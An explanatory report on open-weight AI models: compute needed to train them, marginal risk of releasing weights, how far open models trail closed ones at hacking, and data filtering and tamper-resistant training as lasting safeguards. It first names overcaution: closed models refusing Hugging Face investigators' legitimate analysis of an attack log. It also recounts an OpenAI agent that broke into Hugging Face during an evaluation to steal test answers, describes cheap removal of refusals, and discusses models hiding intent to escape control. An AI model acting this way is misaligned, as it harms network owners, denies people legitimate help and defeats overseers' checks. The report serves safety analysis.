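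The consortium acknowledges that it released Prelude without instruction tuning, alignment or safety filtering, and the model does not refuse anything. The announcement reports many language tests but no test for dangerous knowledge and no outside review. The consortium warns people not to use Prelude as a chatbot without adding safeguards, and promises a post-trained version within weeks. Prelude probably adds little danger, because it has only nine billion weights and much stronger models are already free. But if the consortium released a far more capable model the same way, anyone looking for help with something harmful would get it without having to remove any safeguards.

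### How large the gap in computing is

Researchers often compare models by the number of arithmetic operations in their training. A useful rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per weight for each token during training. It uses about two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues get 6.74 × 10²⁴ with a more detailed count.

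Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months before Apertus. That is about 80 times as many as it took to train Apertus.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
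| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Prelude 9B (2026) | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ (Epoch's estimate) |

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to a model's scale. BLOOM has the most weights of the four public models but took the fewest operations to train, because its developers used much less text.

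Going by Epoch's estimate, Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation to train as the larger Apertus model. The Apertus team estimates that, with everything set up, it could train that model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At the same rate, all 10,752 chips in Alps would need about seven years to perform as many operations as Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Swiss scientists couldn't use the machine for anything else in that time, and the model would be long out of date when it was finished.

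The 80-fold difference in computing does not mean that Grok 4 is 80 times as capable. Each further increase in computing tends to bring a smaller improvement, and results also depend on the quality of the data, the design and the post-training. Swissinfo notes that the original Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Size cannot explain that gap, but the data may explain part of it, since a developer that uses only text it can account for has to leave out some useful material. Leslie Teo, who works on SEA-LION, thinks this restriction affects performance.

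The comparison is also rough, because Epoch inferred its figure from limited public information. The Apertus figure covers only pretraining, while Epoch's covers all of Grok 4's training, including reinforcement learning. The ratio doesn't measure danger either, since a small model trained on specialised biology could be more useful to someone trying to poison people than a huge one trained on novels.

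Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Ticino company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one engineer's estimate, but it fits early users' complaints. Companies that have tried both versions say 1.5 has narrowed the gap on some tasks.

### Who provides the computing power

Switzerland had a large modern supercomputer and was willing to let one project use much of it for months. Other researchers need the machine too, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, concedes that people disagree about this use of public resources.

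The United States spreads its support more widely. Through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the NSF gives researchers access to computing power, data, software and training from several providers. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* lists the pilot among the agency's important investments in AI. A programme like this helps many small projects, but it isn't designed to give one of them thousands of chips for several months. The $152 million project with Ai2 is closer to what a large open model needs, though a chip company supplies part of the money. In January 2026, NSF official Ellen Zegura said the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest end, but she hoped researchers could at least work one level below it, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*.

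The European Union is also investing in AI gigafactories, which are meant to be much larger than the supercomputers of its AI Factories. The European Commission has spoken of about 100,000 advanced chips in each. At the speed that Apertus achieved per chip, a site of that size could match Epoch's figure for Grok 4's training compute in about nine months. This assumes that one project gets the entire site and that the chips work together as efficiently at 25 times the scale of Apertus, which is difficult. Europe could carry out a training run of that size if the gigafactories are built and governments decide to use them in this way.

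Developers who train models on public computers can choose not to release them. The French company OVHcloud trained its Olala mini model on three European supercomputers, Jupiter, MeluXina and Jean Zay. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, the company is giving the weights away under a permissive licence but also plans to make money from the work. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, said that Europeans cannot count on the generosity of certain laboratories in the years to come.

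### Paying for use after release

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes. So once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has taken as many operations as training did.

Running Apertus would take as much computation as training it once the model had processed 45 trillion tokens. Five million people using 10,000 tokens a day each, including the documents they gave it to read, would reach that total in 900 days. Spending on running the model would probably match the cost of training it sooner, because chips usually work less efficiently when answering scattered requests than when training. A popular public model could therefore cost more to run than to build within a few years.

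The universities behind Apertus avoid most of this expense by letting others run the service. More than ten providers offer the model, including Swisscom and the hosting company Infomaniak, according to Blick. With this arrangement, the team sees almost none of the conversations that a company learns from when it runs its own chatbot. Since September 2026, the Swiss company Proton has let people who use Apertus in its assistant opt in to sharing their chats anonymously with the researchers.

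The providers are also responsible for adding filters against jailbreaks, and the Apertus team cannot make them do it.

### Matching the frontier or staying behind it

Public developers can try to catch the leading companies, or accept a lag and aim to be useful anyway. The European Commission is trying to catch up. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as promising that Europe "can match the best". The competition was for a model with more than 400 billion weights. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it used every weight for every token. That is about a fourteenth of Epoch's figure for Grok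 4. EUROPA would need much more data or extensive post-training to reach the frontier of 2025, and the frontier has advanced since then.

Apertus and the NSF take the latter course. Lavrovsky says Apertus is meant to give others a foundation to adapt, not to rival ChatGPT. Zegura, though, thinks researchers have to stay "in shooting distance" of the top, or ideas that work in a small test will have no path to a large one. Sieker and colleagues want one permanently open model at or near the frontier, which would require more than either Lavrovsky or Zegura is asking for.

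A public laboratory that reached the frontier and published its weights would release abilities that nobody had made freely available before. It would have to find the dangers without having seen how people misused a similar model, and it could not take the weights back if it missed one. It would need specialists in biology and computer security, outside reviewers with enough time, and a governing body prepared to hold the model back even after taxpayers had paid for it and ministers had promised to publish it. None of the projects above has documented safeguards close to these. Manual testing by the developers' own team, which may be enough for a model two years behind, would be a reckless way to check one that is ahead.

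A project that stays behind the strongest models can learn from what happened with them. If Magnolfi is right that Apertus 1.0 was two years behind, it roughly matched the best models of late 2023, and by 2025 the world had a good idea of how people had used those models. By then companies, several of them Chinese, were also giving away the weights of stronger models, so withholding Apertus would have kept little from criminals.

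However, public models that stay a fixed time behind the frontier still become more capable as it advances. A public model that is two years behind in late 2028 will be about as capable as the frontier was in late 2026, when Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos because of its ability to find software flaws. The delay helps only if people use it to repair the software and prepare other defences. A developer that relies on this lag for safety would therefore still need to test each new model for specific dangerous abilities and decide beforehand which results would stop a release.

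Staying behind the frontier also makes it harder to keep good people. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier, where companies spend billions on training, and Ai2's board doubted that philanthropic money should fund that work. A public laboratory that accepts a lag will have to hire researchers who care more about openness than about building the most powerful model, and pay them enough to turn down offers from companies like Microsoft.

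## What changes when weights are released

Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos because it had never published the model's weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

### What the developer gives up

People who run a downloaded model can leave out the filters, and also the hidden watermarks that some hosts put into generated text and pictures. Tse and colleagues expect this to make fakes and fraudulent messages harder to trace.

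The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A host can keep records of requests, so its staff may notice a worrying pattern across many conversations even if each request looked harmless. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic learned that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", which it could see partly because the models run on a system it oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running a downloaded model, its developer would not have seen this use and would have had no accounts to ban.

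A company that hosts a model can correct a fault for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work and each user decides whether to switch. Someone who finds the fault useful will keep the old copy. Many products may also use the same few open models, so one uncorrected fault can appear in all of them. Users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it further on harmless material.

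Sometimes the only remedy is to withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Removing such a model from download sites makes it harder to find, but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

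Once a model's weights are released, people can cheaply remove any safeguards that the developer added late in training. Safeguards on hosted models often fail too, but a host that learns of a failure can add a filter, ban users or withdraw the model.

### Why one altered copy serves many people

Removing a safeguard takes some skill and hardware, but only one person has to do it, because the result is another file of weights that anyone can copy. If a skilled person spends 40 hours removing a safeguard and 10,000 people download the altered model, that is about 14 seconds of work per user.

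CBS News reports that a common search term for models with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face. Many of these are probably versions of the same few models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. A developer assessing a model's safeguards should therefore consider the most skilled person who might break them and share the result, since most users of the altered copy will need no special skill.

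Very large models are harder to misuse in this way. Tse and colleagues argue that few people have the machines or expertise to retrain and run them, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one such group could run an altered model and sell access to people who couldn't retrain or run it themselves.

### Marginal risk

The loss of these controls doesn't tell us how much danger a particular release adds. A criminal may already have a similar open model, or may find the same help with a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Their method has six steps. For fraudulent emails, an assessor would:

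1. Describe the threat, including who would send the emails and to whom.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes the fraud easier or more common than existing tools do.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

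When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. Some studies showed that a model could produce something harmful but did not check whether a quick search would turn up the same material.

The method has a weakness if each assessor counts earlier releases as part of the existing risk. Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year, and that each new open model raises the number by 5 percent. The first release brings it to 1,050. The second adds 5 percent of 1,050, and so on:

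1,000 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1,629

If each release increases the number of attacks by 5 percent over the level just before it, ten releases increase it by 63 percent, although every developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of only 5 percent.

A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the same starting year. If it allowed at most 25 percent more attacks than in that year, it would block the fifth release, which would raise the number to about 1,276. The fifth developer might object that its own model adds only 61 attacks and that its rivals had used up most of the allowance. That objection is reasonable, but the order of releases makes no difference to the people attacked. The example leaves out improvements in defence, which could lower the number of attacks between releases.

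### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how long closed models have had the same abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

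AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. AISI then used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations, and because a model may get stuck on a long task when it plans poorly, not only when it lacks hacking skill.

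The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in other fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Epoch AI has estimated the lag between open-weight and closed models more generally, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch's Alexander Barry later made a similar comparison for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

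| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, several tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

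AISI estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The other estimates don't clearly show the same narrowing. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for 2026. Barry's figure is at the top of AISI's range, although Barry and AISI used different tests.

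Epoch's estimate also depends on how it defines catching up. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the closed one is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch warns that even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't train for. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model almost matched the leading models on public mathematics tests, but it scored 42 percent on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

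Some comparisons measure the gap in performance rather than in months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. In a test of attacks on the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

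Averages can hide an occasional success, though. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. An attacker who can keep trying after nine failures may care more about that one success than about the average.

Repeated attempts are also cheap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals in which each attempt at a simulated break-in cost $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with a restricted OpenAI model. Across two break-in scenarios, the DeepSeek model met 73 percent of the objectives, compared with 81 percent for the OpenAI model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

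### What a shorter lag costs defenders

While closed models are ahead, defenders can use them to find software flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Mythos to do this. According to a study summary reproduced by Mediafax, these companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies, and about 40 percent more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws, but the results suggest that companies use a head start.

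Software companies need time to fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose a company needs two months to find the serious flaws in a product and one month to write fixes, and its customers take another four months to install them. If open models are eight months behind, the last customer finishes with a month to spare. If they are five months behind, the slowest customers are exposed for two months.

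The time it takes to release a security fix varies a great deal. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* studied fixes to the Firefox browser and found that the median took 19 days to reach a release. Anthropic considers this fast, since flaws in business software typically take many weeks or months to repair.

Fixes can help attackers too, because changes to a program's public code show where the flaw was. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes how Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. This worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October 2026. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent roughly $100,000. The danger therefore depends on both how good the open models are and how quickly a company delivers its fixes.

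Closed models have since improved greatly again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, though the network had no planted route in. An older OpenAI model failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than intended.

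GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI said in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in closed models' abilities.

### What people gain from the weights

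Researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work, such as examining its internal calculations to learn how it arrives at an answer, or retraining it to see whether a safeguard still works. A company can do this with its own closed model, but most outsiders can only send questions and read the replies. The publication of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. AISI also says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights.

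Published weights also make independent audits easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a new test. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but helped with all ten attack-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

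To measure closed models' full abilities, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which would ordinarily require the companies' cooperation. Anyone with enough computing power can audit an open-weight model and publish the results without asking the developer. But CAISI's report came out three weeks after GLM-5.2's weights, too late to influence the release. The joint test of Kimi K3 produced results four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

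People who run a model themselves can keep their data private. A hospital can use the model on patient records without sending them to another company, and a laboratory can run it on computers with no internet connection. The developer cannot alter or retire copies that other people hold, so a service that depends on one will not suddenly behave differently.

Defenders also benefit from released weights, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's network. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A monitoring system that used a language model noticed the unusual activity.

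The company's staff wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. To explain the attack, they had to submit the attacker's commands and code, but the safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

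The staff turned to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. They used it to work out the order of events, find which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the staff didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not know at the time whose model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had happened during one of its own model evaluations. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account by Hugging Face, which explains that OpenAI was testing an agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The agent had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to cheat. The attack came from a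 company that keeps its best models closed, and the investigation relied partly on an open-weight model.

Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Closed developers could also give investigators a version with fewer restrictions, but the investigators would need approval in advance, and the sensitive logs would still go to another company.

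In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument and urged governments not to prohibit open weights. They said defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Anthropic did not sign the letter. The Hugging Face case supports the claim that open weights can help a defender, but one case cannot show whether they help defenders more than attackers overall.

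### Which harms have already happened

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sexual images of children. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. This evidence comes from actual use rather than laboratory tests of what a model might do. It shows that people will alter and share open models for serious abuse. But image generators are a different kind of system from large language models, so it is weak evidence about whether a language model would help someone build a weapon.

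Most of the evidence on hacking comes from tests, which show that open-weight models can at least occasionally break into weakly defended networks. But a real attacker also has to choose a target, get the attack to it and avoid detection. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) repeats his earlier argument that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of serious flaws and more reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

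It will be hard to tell how much open models contribute to such waves, because the number of reported flaws also rises when defenders use AI to find them first. The developer of an open model also cannot see who uses it, so a lack of public evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model. Even Hugging Face, with its detailed log, could not tell at first whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model.

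The evidence on biological weapons is even less direct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a test by the nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology. The model refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but measured its willingness to answer and the detail of its answers, not their accuracy. Even with correct answers, making a weapon would still require difficult laboratory work.

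Biology and hacking also call for different precautions. Deaths from an epidemic are permanent, while a company can repair its software and restore its files after a break-in. Defenders use hacking knowledge in their ordinary work, as the Hugging Face case shows, so removing it from a model would hurt them too. Data filtering may be more practical for the most dangerous parts of biology.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments can wait for a first serious incident before banning open weights. Most past attempts at bioterrorism killed nobody, and the essay argues that AI will probably make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. A small attack would then cause alarm, and governments would ban open weights. The essay acknowledges that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first. Even if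 one did, a ban would prevent new releases but leave existing copies in people's hands, including copies of the model that had helped the attacker.

### Whether openness makes loss of control more likely

AI systems might also escape human control and cause harm without anyone asking them to. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai. Z.ai publishes the GLM models, so it has a commercial interest in whether publishing weights is found to increase the risk.

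The essay on Astral Codex Ten argues that openness adds to the danger in principle. Even if a developer trained a model never to act against people, anyone with the weights could retrain it, so no open-weight model can be permanently safe.

According to the essay, however, this extra danger is likely to be limited. If closed models stay about six months ahead and their developers learn to control them, those models could help people prepare for a dangerous open one. The essay also notes that nobody, including the companies with closed models, yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was running on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

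The disagreement is partly about what evidence to expect. Tse and colleagues would wait for signs that openness increases the risk. The essay argues that a very capable system trying to escape control would hide its intentions until it could succeed, so there might be no small incident as a warning. If so, those signs could appear after the system's weights were public.

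## Safeguards that stay in a model after release

Users can turn off a downloaded model's filters and cheaply undo its refusals, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, or train the model so that hazardous knowledge is hard to restore.

Researchers judge both methods by their tamper resistance, which *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) defines as the difficulty of recovering a suppressed ability by training the released model further. Ideally, recovery would take nearly as much effort as training a new model, so the published weights would save an attacker almost nothing. No known method makes recovery impossible, because enough further training on the right text undoes any safeguard.

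### Screening the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, is one of the most detailed public tests of data filtering. The researchers tried to produce models with no knowledge of biology useful for weapons. As a stand-in for truly dangerous material, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice quiz on topics such as virus engineering and the history of bioweapons.

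Their main training collection held about 410 million web documents. It would be expensive to have a language model read them all, so the team screened them in two stages:

1. A simple program checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the collection, and about 92 percent pass at this point.
2. A small language model called ModernBERT reads the rest and scores each one for hazardous content. The team discards those that score above a threshold.

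To make the word list, the team had a larger model pick out specialised terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as hazardous. They trained the second-stage model on about 198,000 labelled documents. These included papers rewritten as lectures, exams or magazine articles, because hazardous knowledge on the web does not always look like a research paper.

Building and running the whole system took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²² to train one of the models:

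2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83 percent

Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time. The run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours it took to train a model. However, many of the 80 chips may have been idle while ordinary processors searched for words.

### The harmless documents that go too

The word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set, but 56 percent of everything it flagged was harmless. The second stage corrects many of these mistakes. However, the team set a low threshold for removing text because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. Even with both stages, they discarded Wikipedia's entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a short article on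 combining antibiotics. Losing the basketball entry matters little, but a medical user would want the model to be trained on text like the antibiotics article.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of three models answered correctly. In the "separate answers" version of the quiz, the model is never shown the four options together, so it cannot choose by comparing them. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either version.

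| Filter | Hazard quiz, multiple choice | Hazard quiz, separate answers | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

On the harder version of the quiz, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They did somewhat better on multiple choice, perhaps because the answer choices in such tests can give away the correct one. On the original quiz, always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent. The team had already dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

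Filtering did not noticeably harm general ability. The small gain in the last row comes mostly from one reading test and is probably due to chance or to the text that replaced what the team removed. But broad tests can miss damage in neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi looked for this after filtering medicine out of the training data for a model with about a billion weights. Its error on biology questions rose about a third as much as its error on medical questions, while its error on general questions hardly changed.

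### How well filtering holds

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material removed from their training data, by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the hazardous stand-in papers. The models were still resistant at the end. Earlier protections, which developers had added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models also kept their protection when the team trained them further on harmless text. After training on Wikipedia articles, as a company might train a model on its own documents, they scored no better on the hazard quiz. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous topics, quickly stopped working under the same training.

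But 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $50 at $1.50 per chip-hour, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The team acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand for little more money. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training text, since WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody yet knows how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

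Filtering training data does not help when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. A filtered model that can search the web, or that a user has given a stack of papers, could still explain hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could use it without the model, so the model might add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project in which someone has to know what to look for. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no direct test of whether large models also search better in fields they know.

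Circuit breaking partly fills this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when given the summary. But when the team retrained the models and also supplied the text, none of the defences worked.

All this evidence comes from models that were weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the original quiz, and never turned the models into assistants. A quiz also tests factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

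### Newer tests of filtering

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a web page with two medical sentences would lose only those sentences. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, fewer than those of O'Brien and colleagues, and filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. If this trend continues at much greater sizes, it is good news for developers of large open models.

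Glarou and Jaggi's results are less encouraging. They filtered medical text out of the training data, again as a harmless stand-in, and then measured how much of it a filtered model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Their largest filtered model, with about a billion weights, needed only 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models had resisted training on 3,000 times as many.

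Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs to know particular facts to answer a quiz. A small model with little training also never learns much medicine, so a filtered one has less to catch up on. A claim that a model "withstood" a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless the developer says what would have counted as failure.

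Developers of AI models for biology already rely on filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins. Both teams chose this safeguard before anyone had tested how well it resists tampering in such models.

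### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering training data works best when a model can learn the unwanted ability only from a small, recognisable set of documents. A method for altering a particular virus, for example, consists of precise facts found mostly in specialist papers, and a model is unlikely to work them out from unrelated documents.

Filtering training data works much less well on general habits, such as being abusive or going along with bad requests. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these habits do not depend on rare facts, so removing examples does not remove the ability. It may even make the model worse at recognising what it should refuse.

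Hacking skill consists partly of facts, such as the details of a known flaw, and a filter could remove some of those. The rest overlaps with ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to understand what the code does and notice where it departs from what the programmer intended, and it has to do the same to fix a bug. Filtering out everything that teaches this would make the model bad at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the filtering of such skills as an open question.

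The same review reports that filtering can fail in biology if it is too narrow. The protection seems to last when developers remove most of a scientific field, but not when they remove a niche topic within one, perhaps because the model can fill a small gap from related material. A developer who wants durable protection may therefore have to remove much harmless biology along with the dangerous part. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. O'Brien and Casper also helped write the review, so its favourable view of filtering is not independent of their own experiment.

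### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining. Once a model is trained, they can instead try unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals toward random values when the input concerns the unwanted topic and keeps them unchanged on other topics.

Ordinary unlearning tends to cover knowledge up without removing it, so a little retraining brings it back. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack works badly. The algorithm looks for weights that give the lowest score on a formula such as:

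score = error on ordinary text − λ × error on hazardous text after the simulated attack

The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for protection. Suppose λ is 0.1. A model with an error of 2.00 on ordinary text and 2.10 on hazardous text after the attack scores 2.00 − 0.21 = 1.79. Another model, with errors of 2.05 and 3.00, scores 2.05 − 0.30 = 1.75. A lower score is better, so training will favour the second model, which is slightly worse at ordinary work but much harder to make dangerous.

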